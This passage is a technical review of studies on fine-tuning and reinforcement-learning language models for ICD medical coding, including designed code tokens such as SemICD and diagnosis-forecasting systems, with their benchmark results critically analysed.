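Training on the list alone did not help on real discharge summaries. All three Llama models scored 0.01% or less afterward, although the largest had scored 2.36% before.

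Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, gave this kind of training a fairer trial. They used Germany's alphabetical index of diagnoses, which lists 13,600 descriptions for 809 tumour codes, or about 17 wordings per code. By putting each description into several versions of the same question, and adding related tasks such as telling tumours from other diseases, they built 518,116 question-answer pairs. They trained eight open models on the pairs and tested them on 2,024 short diagnosis texts from the tumour records of the University Medical Center Mainz. The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the models:

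| Model | Exact code, before | Exact code, after | Category, before | Category, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4 | 40.6 | 31.5 | 73.4 |
| Mistral NeMo (12B) | 9.2 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.8 | 48.7 | 67.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.8 | 57.5 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

The figures are slightly inflated, because Lenz and colleagues left out answers that were not well-formed codes and picked each model's best stage of training by its score on the test texts. Even so, gains of 30 to 40 points on the exact code are far larger than the changes of −1.2 to +4.3 points from putting five examples in the prompt.

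Llama 3.3 70B gained 34 points on the exact code but only 9 on the category. It could already identify most of the categories, and the training mainly taught it the characters that follow them. When the three Qwen3 models reasoned step by step before answering, they sometimes did slightly better on categories but no better on exact codes, and they took over 100 times as long. This is what one would expect if the models miss exact codes because they haven't memorized them.

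Part of the remaining shortfall comes from texts that lack the information needed for a full code. Two reviewers checked 100 texts and, after consulting others, concluded that 70 contained enough information for the full code, 19 only enough for the category and 11 not enough for either. "Tumour of the right kidney", for instance, could be C64 (malignant), D30.0 (benign) or D41.0 (uncertain). The ceiling for full codes is therefore about 70%, and the best model reached 57.5%.

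After the first pass through the training data, the models kept improving on the catalogue entries but not on the hospital's texts. The number of wordings per code may matter more than repetition. Lenz and colleagues also trained the models on ICD-O, the separate classification for tumours, whose catalogue has only about three descriptions for each tumour-site code. Accuracy on those codes reached only 22% to 40%, which they attribute partly to the shortage of synonyms. As in the test by Hou and colleagues, the training data covered the whole tumour chapter, so the test contained new wordings but no codes that were missing from the training data.

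### Training on hospital records

To code real notes, Hou and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They tested it on 2,211 other summaries, mostly of patients with circulatory disease. The first code the model gave matched the hospital's in 69.2% of cases and had the right category in 87.2%. Over the first four codes, the rates were 64.3% and 75.8%. These scores mostly cover one group of diseases and only the top of each code list, so codes the model missed further down did not lower them.

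Hou and colleagues also sorted 535 wrong codes from 200 summaries. In 42% of them, nothing in the summary supported the code, and in 38% the summary mentioned the problem but lacked the findings needed for a definite diagnosis. Another 12% broke a coding rule, as when the model coded high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease separately although a single code, I12.9, covers both. The last 8% came from misread context, such as a past cervical cancer coded as a current one. The scheme has no group for codes that are wrong only in their numbering. Yet 397 of the 681 wrong first codes were in the right category, so the researchers presumably counted some such codes under missing findings.

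*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* offers a more controlled comparison of training methods. The study used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, and scored every method on the same MIMIC records, with either the 50 most frequent codes or the full list. It compared:

1. Prompting, with or without three similar coded notes as examples and a request to reason first.
2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the hospital's code list for each note, token by token.
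3. Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage, with the F1 of each answer as the reward.
4. The same reinforcement learning with hints during training. The hints named codes that the model had missed earlier, with a preference for rare ones.

The reinforcement learning method, called GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each note and compares them with one another. If r is an answer's F1, its advantage is

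A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose seven answers have an F1 of 0.4 and one has 0.8. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.13, so the best answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The reward depends on the whole set of codes, whereas the loss in the supervised stage depends only on how well the model predicts the next token.

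These are the micro-F1 scores of Qwen3-4B, in percent, with PLM-ICD trained on the same records:

| Records and codes | Best prompt | Supervised | Reinforcement | With hints | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, top 50 | 18.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| MIMIC-III, full list | 5.7 | 45.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 59.7 |
| MIMIC-IV, top 50 | 11.7 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, full list | 3.0 | 52.0 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 59.6 |

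Supervised training accounts for most of the improvement. Some of that gain has little to do with medical knowledge, because the prompted models often broke the output format or wrote invalid codes. In the top-50 tests, the prompts also didn't specify which 50 codes counted, while the trained models had learned them from the examples.

The study concludes that tests based on prompting alone greatly underestimate language models, which is true of the two it tested. Those models have only 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, however, and their prompting results do not describe large models. In the test by Cohen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a micro-F1 of 42.8 on MIMIC-IV summaries with prompting alone, compared with 3.0 in this study. A large model therefore has much less to gain from learning the format. The study notes that larger models might respond differently to the same training.

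Reinforcement learning added 7 to 11 points on the full code lists but at most 1 point on the top 50. This difference may explain why Singh and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3 model of the same size to descend the code tree, found that reinforcement learning gave no benefit over further supervised training on the same 3,000 notes. They tested it only with the 50 most common codes, because the full list would have taken two to three days of computing. Their reward also differed, since half of it was partial credit for codes on the right path through the tree.

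Qwen3-4B remained weak on rare codes. On the full MIMIC-IV list, it reached a macro-F1 of 20.0 after supervised training, 20.6 after reinforcement learning and 21.2 with the hints, while PLM-ICD reached 23.7. The gap was wider on MIMIC-III, where Qwen3-4B scored 20.0 and PLM-ICD scored 28.3. The tests also left out codes with fewer than ten training cases, so they don't cover the rarest codes.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* attributes the gap to how the two kinds of model answer. PLM-ICD scores every code on its list, while a language model has to recall a code before it can write it. PLM-ICD never reads or writes a code as a string, so its lead on rare codes can't come from learning more about how a code's characters combine.

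All the test notes came from the same hospital as the training notes, so the trained Qwen models, like the older classifiers, may have scored as well as they did partly because they learned that hospital's coding habits.

### A reward that follows the tree

An F1 reward gives no credit for near misses. *DeepICD-R1* (Röhr, Steffek and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that gives separate credit for the chapter, the category and the full code. If the right answer is S72.001A, for a broken right hip, S72.002A (the left hip) would earn credit for the chapter and category, and S82.001A (a broken kneecap) only for the chapter. According to the group's model card, *DeepICD-R1-7B* (DATEXIS), the reward also covers the format of the answer and can include a second language model's score for the reasoning.

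Partial credit should matter most when correct answers are rare, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same note. If all eight answers are wrong, an exact-match reward gives each of them zero and the model learns nothing from that note. The reward by levels still gives higher scores to answers in the right category.

The model's task was harder than coding a finished record. It had to predict the first code the hospital would eventually assign, using an admission note without the sections that would reveal the diagnosis or treatment. The best results in the paper, from DATEXIS's *DeepICD-R1-Llama-8B*, were macro-F1 scores of 59.5 for the chapter, 15.6 for the category and 4.3 for the full code. Scores fall most between chapter and category, where the model has to identify the disease from early information.

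That best version, based on Llama 3.1 8B, first learned from more than 90,000 written chains of reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning. Either stage alone gave weaker results, and scores dropped sharply without the written reasoning. Röhr and colleagues also credit the hierarchical reward. But the comparisons on the model card cover only whole training stages and whole rewards, so they don't separate the effect of partial credit from the effect of credit for a fully correct code.

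### Artificial notes

Training on real notes risks patients' privacy, because language models can memorise parts of their training text. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Llama 3 70B on artificial notes. They reduced real documents to descriptions of their structure and style, chose an ICD-10-CM code at random along with others that might accompany it, and had a language model write a note to match. A search program then proposed codes for each part of the note, and a language model chose among them and recorded the evidence.

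On artificial notes kept out of the training, the exact-match F1 rose from 0.180 to 0.704. The F1 was 0.864 for the category, and 0.629 when the model also had to locate the evidence for the code. Cook and colleagues take the gradual decline from category to exact code as a sign that the model learned how diagnoses relate in the hierarchy. The decline can't show this by itself, because an exactly right code is always in the right category, so nearly any model would score higher on categories.

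The high scores also depend on which codes are counted as correct. In a second test, clinical experts reviewed 100 artificial notes and accepted or rejected each code that the automatic procedure had assigned. Against the accepted codes, the model's F1 was only 0.44, with a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.32.

The model's precision had been about 0.85 on the automatic labels for the same three subject areas (advanced illness, frailty and social circumstances). If it reproduced the automatic labels equally well in both tests, the experts must have rejected roughly three in five of them (1 − 0.32/0.85 = 0.62). The model may therefore have learned to overcode from its training labels. The experts judged only codes already on the list, so the recall figure leaves out conditions that the automatic procedure missed.

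The training also had a small cost elsewhere. Average accuracy on nine medical question sets fell from 82.9% to 79.9%.

Three of these studies report scores for both the category and the exact code, which allows a rough comparison of the errors that remain after training. Scores are in percent, and the last column gives the share of the points lost on exact codes that scoring by category recovers.

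| Study | Test | Category | Exact code | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | First code, mostly circulatory patients | 87.2 | 69.2 | 58% |
| Lenz and colleagues, best model | Short tumour texts | 83.3 | 57.5 | 61% |
| Cook and colleagues | All codes in artificial notes (F1) | 86.4 | 70.4 | 54% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which coded MIMIC-IV summaries without special training, the same calculation gives about 20%. Much of the contrast comes from differences between the tests, so it is weak evidence that training removes the larger errors and leaves mostly wrong code endings. The first two tests require a single diagnosis, so a model can't lose points by overlooking secondary conditions. In the German texts, missing detail alone could explain most of the gap between category and exact code. The artificial notes may also state their conditions more plainly than hospital notes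 do.

### Sixty-seven outpatient notes

Yuan and colleagues tried much less training data. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Haiku-3 on the 67 outpatient notes that they had set aside for training, in four versions that differed only in what the model had to write. These are the exact-match F1 scores on their 120 test notes, in percent:

| What the model writes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
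| Codes only | 32.7 | 0.0 |
| Descriptions only | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| Description, then code | 30.4 | 52.0 |
| Code, then description | 40.6 | 56.9 |

A score of zero means that the model didn't get a single code right in 120 notes, not even a common one such as I10. A breakdown of the output seems a more likely cause than forgetting some codes, though Yuan and colleagues don't say what the model wrote. Training models to answer with codes alone can work, as it did with many thousands of examples in both Hou and colleagues' study and *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*

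The gain of 16.3 points in the last row must come mostly from Haiku-3 learning which conditions the coders report and how to retrieve codes it had already stored. The training can't have taught it the code list, because outpatient notes in this collection have about two codes each, so 67 of them contain fewer than 200 of the roughly 70,000 billable codes. Verification after training added little.

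A language model writes from left to right, so a description that follows the code can't help the model choose it. If descriptions helped in the last row, they did so during training, perhaps by strengthening the link between each code and its meaning. Writing the description first lets the model name the condition before it looks for the code, but this scored lower than writing the code first, both before and after training. With 120 test notes, the 5-point difference after training could be partly due to chance.

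## Replacing code strings with designed tokens

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Haiku-3 and showed that the form in which a model writes its answer can greatly change its score. Some researchers have gone further and stopped asking the model for ICD codes. They give each code a new name made of a few tokens, chosen so that related codes have names that begin the same way, and train the model to write these names. A lookup table then translates each name back into an ICD code.

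Researchers call such names Semantic IDs, an idea that comes from recommendation systems. In *SMI*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 system called TIGER that computed a short sequence of tokens from the content of each item in a catalogue, with similar items sharing their first tokens.

Semantic IDs could help with medical codes in two ways. Each token stands for one step down a hierarchy, whereas an ordinary tokenizer splits S72.001A into whatever pieces are in its vocabulary. A rare code also shares its first tokens with more common related codes, so a model can learn part of the rare code's ID from notes about the common ones.

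Most medical systems with designed tokens use them as input. The tokens represent a patient's past diagnoses for a model that makes predictions, such as the risk of death, and they only need to carry enough information for those predictions. In coding, the tokens are the output, and every one must be correct, including the last, because a single wrong token produces a wrong code.

### How SemICD names a code

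Cheng and colleagues use designed tokens as output in SemICD, a system they published in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. A program writes a profile of each ICD code, with its chapter, block, category, official description, a matching term from the UMLS thesaurus and up to five synonyms.
2. An embedding model turns each profile into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program sorts the codes into up to 128 groups, divides each group into up to 128 smaller ones, and divides those once more. The three group numbers form the code's path.
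4. The language model's vocabulary gains one new token for each group number at each level. If several codes share a path, each gets an extra token to tell them apart.
5. The language model trains on coded notes and learns to write the new tokens instead of ICD codes. Two auxiliary tasks teach it to write a code's tokens from its profile and the profile from the tokens.
6. When the trained model codes a new note, a program blocks any token that doesn't lead to an existing code, and then looks up the ICD code for each finished path.

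The clustering in step 3 uses k-means, a standard method. Each code joins the group j whose centre μⱼ is nearest to the code's list of numbers h, meaning that the distance ‖h − μⱼ‖ is smallest. Three levels of 128 groups allow about two million paths (128³) with only 384 path tokens (3 × 128). The clustering gave 99.79% of the ICD-10-CM codes a path of their own, so very few needed the extra token.

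Cheng and colleagues illustrate the result with three codes for heart failure. In systolic heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and in diastolic heart failure it doesn't fill properly.

| Code | Meaning | Path in SemICD |
|---|---|---|
| I50.21 | Acute systolic heart failure | 40, 109, 0 |
| I50.31 | Acute diastolic heart failure | 40, 109, 1 |
| I50.22 | Chronic systolic heart failure | 40, 110, 0 |

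I50.21 and I50.22 are siblings in the official tree because the fourth character encodes the kind of heart failure and the fifth encodes whether it is acute or chronic. SemICD reverses this order and puts the two acute codes together. If a note makes clear only that the heart failure is acute, a model can therefore write the first two tokens before selecting the kind. The official order would be more convenient for a note that states the kind but leaves the timing unclear.

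The new tokens express hierarchy but not composition, because the numbering restarts in every group. A third token of 0 means "systolic" in both heart failure paths only because the program numbers groups in order of their smallest ICD code, and it means something different in other parts of the classification. SemICD tests whether a better hierarchy helps a model, but it can't show whether a model would benefit from tokens that keep one meaning everywhere, as the encounter letter does in injury codes.

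### Related diseases in different chapters

Cheng and colleagues also argue that the official tree separates diseases that belong together. Their example is G46.2, a syndrome caused by a blocked artery at the back of the brain. The syndrome is in the nervous system chapter and the infarction that causes it is in the circulatory chapter, even though the coding instructions require both codes. Likewise, a cancer of the lining of the lung is among the tumours, while the fluid it causes around the lung is among the respiratory diseases.

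The paper doesn't report whether SemICD gives either pair similar tokens. It may not, because each profile names the code's official chapter, block and category, which makes the two codes in a pair less similar.

It is also unclear whether similar tokens would help with such pairs. A shared beginning helps when a model has to choose between codes, as with acute systolic and acute diastolic heart failure. For G46.2 and the infarction, the model has to write both codes, and the first tokens of one don't prompt it to add the other.

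### Results on hospital notes

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on MIMIC-III, with its ICD-9 codes, and on the ICD-10-CM part of MIMIC-IV. One version of each model wrote SemICD's tokens and the other wrote plain ICD codes. These are the micro-F1 scores in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Model | MIMIC-III, plain codes | MIMIC-III, SemICD | Gain | MIMIC-IV, plain codes | MIMIC-IV, SemICD | Gain |
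|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.15 | 53.65 | 3.50 | 53.40 | 56.35 | 2.95 |
| Gemma3-1B | 49.16 | 52.96 | 3.80 | 48.54 | 56.54 | 8.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.41 | 57.69 | 2.28 | 58.17 | 59.51 | 1.34 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.08 | 56.58 | 2.50 | 57.14 | 58.87 | 1.73 |

SemICD outperformed plain codes in all eight comparisons. The largest gain, 8.00 points for Gemma3-1B on MIMIC-IV, is probably due in large part to a weak baseline. With plain codes, the other three models scored about 3 points higher on MIMIC-IV than on MIMIC-III, while Gemma3-1B scored slightly lower. The other seven gains range from 1.34 to 3.80 points.

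The gains were smaller for the 4-billion-parameter models than for the smaller model of the same family. Perhaps larger models learn more about plain codes on their own. If the trend continues, a model the size of GPT-5 would gain very little, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Precision rose more than recall. For Qwen3-0.6B on MIMIC-IV, precision went from 53.38% to 58.53% and recall from 53.43% to 54.33%. For every 100 codes the hospital assigned, the plain-code version wrote about 100 codes, of which 53 were right and 47 wrong. SemICD wrote about 93, of which 54 were right and 39 wrong, so it still missed about 46 of the hospital's codes. Correcting a near miss removes one wrong code and adds one right code. SemICD wrote eight fewer wrong codes but only one more right code, so most of the gain came from writing fewer codes.

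The plain-code versions also wrote only valid codes, so SemICD's lead doesn't come from preventing fabricated ones.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test a classifier such as PLM-ICD on the same records, so their results can't show whether SemICD would beat one.

Rare codes should benefit most from shared tokens, because the model has few other examples to learn from. The results for Qwen3-0.6B on MIMIC-IV, by how often each code appears in the training notes, only partly bear this out:

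| Times seen in training | Gain | SemICD | Plain codes | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.62 | 4.15 | 3.53 | 11,279 |
| 11–50 | 3.02 | 19.03 | 16.01 | 2,711 |
| 51–100 | 3.79 | 29.12 | 25.33 | 760 |
| 101–500 | 4.07 | 41.73 | 37.66 | 887 |
| More than 500 | 2.49 | 63.24 | 60.75 | 444 |

Codes seen at most ten times make up 70% of the list. SemICD raised the score on these codes only from 3.53 to 4.15, so the model still got nearly all of them wrong. A shared beginning can lead the model to the right group of codes, but the model still needs examples to learn which code in the group a note describes.

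### What the control experiments separate

SemICD differs from the plain-code version in several ways at once. It has new tokens, it groups related codes, and it trains on code profiles as well as notes. Cheng and colleagues removed these features one at a time, again with Qwen3-0.6B on MIMIC-IV:

| Version | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SemICD | 56.35 | 8.10 |
| Without the task of writing the profile from the tokens | 55.91 | 7.86 |
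| Without the task of writing the tokens from the profile | 55.22 | 7.45 |
| Without either auxiliary task | 54.30 | 7.14 |
| One new token for each code | 54.00 | 6.92 |
| SemICD's token sequences, shuffled among the codes | 53.74 | 6.44 |
| Plain ICD codes | 53.40 | 6.29 |

The version with shuffled sequences is the most informative control. It has the same tokens and paths as the full system, but unrelated codes share their first tokens. It scores 2.61 points lower, so the benefit depends on which codes the tokens group together, and adding new tokens alone helps little.

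The version with one token for each code has no token boundaries inside codes, yet it beat plain codes by only 0.60 points. Awkward token boundaries therefore seem to be a minor cause of wrong codes for a small model with thousands of training notes. Some of the benefit of removing them may be hidden, though, because a new token starts without meaning and the model loses whatever it had learned about the old code string.

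Without the auxiliary tasks, SemICD beat plain ICD codes by 0.90 points. The other 2.05 points of its lead appeared only when the model also learned to connect tokens with descriptions. The table has no version that writes plain codes and also trains on the profiles, so it doesn't show whether plain codes would gain as much from that training.

If profile training helped plain codes as much as it helped SemICD, the plain-code version would reach about 55.45 and SemICD's lead would shrink from 2.95 points to 0.90. If it didn't help plain codes at all, the lead would stay the same. The shuffled version seems to have kept the auxiliary tasks and still barely beat plain codes, which suggests that descriptions help little when the tokens have no meaningful order. But plain ICD codes do have a meaningful order, so this result doesn't show how much profile training would help them.

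Another useful control would build the tokens from the official tree, with one each for the chapter, block, category and so on. The existing tests can't show whether clustering by meaning adds anything to ICD's own hierarchy, because the profiles already contain the official headings. Such identifiers can be simple. Song and colleagues' *SMI* describes E11.2, type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, by the path 3, 3.3, 50, E11, E11.2, which runs through three levels of a standard grouping of diseases before reaching the ICD category. But *SMI* uses these paths as input for predictions, not as the output of coding.

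### Other ways to build the tokens

A poor choice of clustering method can remove most of the new tokens' advantage over plain codes. Cheng and colleagues tried two alternatives to the original method, keeping the embeddings and the number of levels the same. The original method scored 56.35, compared with 55.42 for residual k-means and 53.96 for a neural network called RQ-VAE.

Residual k-means is interesting because it comes closer to composition. It sorts all the codes into groups, subtracts the centre of its group from each code's list of numbers, and then sorts the remainders of all the codes together. If r₀ is a code's original list and μ is the centre of its group, the next round works with

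r₁ = r₀ − μ.

A token in the second position can thus mark a feature that codes from many branches have in common. In *SHARK*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues found one such token on 106 diagnosis codes, 105 of which shared "unspecified" or a similarly vague term. Their method also gave essential hypertension (I10) and high blood fats (E78.5) shared tokens, although ICD puts them in different chapters.

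It isn't clear why this method did slightly worse at coding than SemICD's. The method gave only 29.9% of codes a unique path, so most needed an extra token that carries no meaning. A fairer test of composition would use enough levels or groups to give nearly every code its own path.

All these designs share a weakness with tree search. The model writes the tokens in order, so a wrong first token sends it into the wrong part of the hierarchy, and blocking invalid paths can't correct the mistake. SemICD reduces this risk by keeping the four most promising sequences as it writes. The model also can't write a code that has no entry in the lookup table, so each October's new codes would need new entries and probably some further training.

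### Designed tokens as input

*Multimodal Medical Code Tokenizer* (Su, Messica and colleagues, 2025) presents MedTok, which represents medical codes as tokens for models that predict outcomes from health records. It covers 617,490 codes from eight systems, including ICD-9, ICD-10-CM and lists of drugs. For each code, one program encodes the official description and another encodes the code's links to diseases and drugs in a database of medical relationships. MedTok then represents the code by the closest entries in a shared set of tokens. In tests on MIMIC, a set of 12,000 tokens, about one for every fifty codes, worked best.

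Su and colleagues replaced the usual tokens, one for each code, with designed tokens in five prediction models. The tasks were to predict death, readmission, length of stay, the types of disease a patient has and which of five drugs the patient would receive. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, on which 1 is perfect. The average gain over the five tasks was 3.29 points on MIMIC-III and 2.67 on MIMIC-IV. The abstract's larger figures, 4.10 and 4.78, are for the drug task alone. On a third set of records, which includes outpatients, the abstract's figure of 11.30 is the gain for predicting death, and the average over all seven tasks was about 5.0.

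None of the five models is a general-purpose language model. Su and colleagues came closest to testing one when they put MedTok's tokens before medical questions given to Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points on 227 expert questions, which is about five more correct answers, and by 0.3 points on 158 basic ones.

*Towards Efficient and Interpretable Medical Concept Representation via Ontology-driven Residual Vector Quantization* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MedRQ, which combines residual clustering with guidance from medical classifications. Like MedTok, it supplies tokens to prediction models.

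*SMI* doesn't train any new tokens. For each code, it adds up the embeddings of every heading on the official path:

e(code) = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅.

Song and colleagues tested whether a code's embedding lies closer to its parent's than to an unrelated entry's. With BioBERT, an older language model trained on medical papers, it did for 85.1% of entries at the top of the hierarchy but only 58.6% at the bottom. *SMI* did much better, partly because a code's sum includes its parent's embedding. The BioBERT result is more informative because it suggests that official descriptions alone convey the broad groups much better than the fine distinctions.

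### Predicting the next diagnosis

Two systems output new tokens, but they forecast a patient's diagnoses at the next visit from the codes of earlier visits. In *Memorize and Rank*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MERA, which gives every disease its own single token. They first trained language models to match codes to definitions and definitions to codes, and to name the groups each code belongs to. They then trained the models on patients' histories.

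The tokens in MERA have no internal structure, so Ma and colleagues put the ICD hierarchy into the training instead. For every group in the tree that contains a correct diagnosis, the model pays a penalty of

−log(probability of the correct codes in the group / probability of all codes in the group).

If the heart failure codes together have a probability of 0.20 and the correct one has 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.4. The model can lower the penalty by moving probability from the other heart failure codes to the correct one. Removing this penalty lowered the weighted F1, an average that gives common diagnoses more weight, by 10.34 points on MIMIC-III, while removing the training on definitions lowered it by 2.33.

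*Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) presents CARing, a system in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads and writes the same designed tokens. Each disease has three tokens, computed by residual clustering from its name and its path in the ICD tree. The model learns to translate between tokens and disease names, reads artificial descriptions in which tokens replace the names, and then learns to reason about a patient's history before it names a diagnosis.

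In the last stage of training, the model makes 16 attempts to diagnose each patient. If c attempts name the same correct diagnosis, each earns a reward of 1/c, so four attempts that all name heart failure earn one point in total, while four that name different correct diagnoses earn four. Rewarding every correct attempt equally lowered the weighted F1 from 23.57 to 18.88, because the model settled on a few safe diagnoses. The shared reward raised it to 25.41, and extra training on diagnoses the attempts missed raised it to 27.58.

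The table compares CARing with the best specialised model and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model not trained for the task. Recall at 30 is the share of the actual diagnoses that appear among a model's 30 best guesses. Scores are in percent.

| System | MIMIC-III, weighted F1 | MIMIC-III, recall at 30 | MIMIC-IV, weighted F1 | MIMIC-IV, recall at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARing, with reasoning | 27.58 | 46.04 | 26.62 | 46.52 |
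| CARing, without reasoning | 25.09 | 43.85 | 24.58 | 43.57 |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 30.84 | 42.57 | 27.16 | 39.71 |
| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 30.60 | 40.89 | 30.22 | 38.90 |
| BoxLM (specialised) | 22.48 | 41.82 | 21.07 | 41.67 |

CARing found more of the diagnoses, but DeepSeek had the higher weighted F1. DeepSeek received only plain ICD codes, without names, and answered in plain codes. Its result is evidence against the view that language models can't interpret code strings. It doesn't show that plain codes are better than designed tokens, because DeepSeek is a far more capable model than Qwen3-1.7B.

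Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version of CARing that reads and writes ordinary codes, so the contribution of its tokens is unknown. They compared tokens built from disease names alone with tokens built from names and ICD paths. With the paths, 90.5% of diseases shared a first token mainly with others from the same top-level ICD group, compared with 69.4% without them. Recall at 30 rose only from 38.97 to 39.73, so much closer agreement with the official tree made little difference to the predictions.

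The training also damaged the model's other abilities. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 88% to 52% after it had learned the tokens and the artificial descriptions, and recovered to 63% when the researchers mixed in general text. Cheng and colleagues don't report whether SemICD causes similar damage, though such damage would matter less in a model used only for medical coding.

### Why forecasting is a poor test of coding

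A coder works from a document that describes the patient's conditions, while a forecasting model predicts what a later document will contain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two tasks use different evidence. Forecasting doesn't require deciphering abbreviations, interpreting "possible pneumonia" or deciding whether a remark in the history deserves a code, which are among the main sources of error on real notes.

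Forecasting is also scored differently from coding. A list of 30 guesses that contains half of the right diagnoses is a good forecast, but a claim listing all 30 would be full of surplus codes. In SHARK's tests, the model had to predict only broad disease groups, 285 of them on MIMIC-III, so it could succeed without knowing any full code. On that dataset, SHARK's precision measure for the top ten guesses was 50.56% with its own tokens and 48.39% with random ones. This shows some benefit from meaningful tokens, but the tests didn't measure it at the level of detail that billing requires.

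Past codes can also reveal much of the answer. Someone with high blood pressure at one visit will probably have I10 at the next, so a model can score well by repeating the codes for chronic conditions. Repetition doesn't help when a code must change, as when a broken right hip coded as S72.001A during treatment becomes S72.001D once it is healing normally.

Ma and colleagues' results show that a model can recall fewer codes than another and still forecast better. After training on codes and definitions, the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave the right code for 0% of definitions but reached a weighted F1 of 25.50 in forecasting. GPT-4, which had no special training, gave the right code for 45% of definitions but scored only 6.46 in forecasting. Llama 2 7B learned 99.87% of the codes, and its forecasts scored 32.77.
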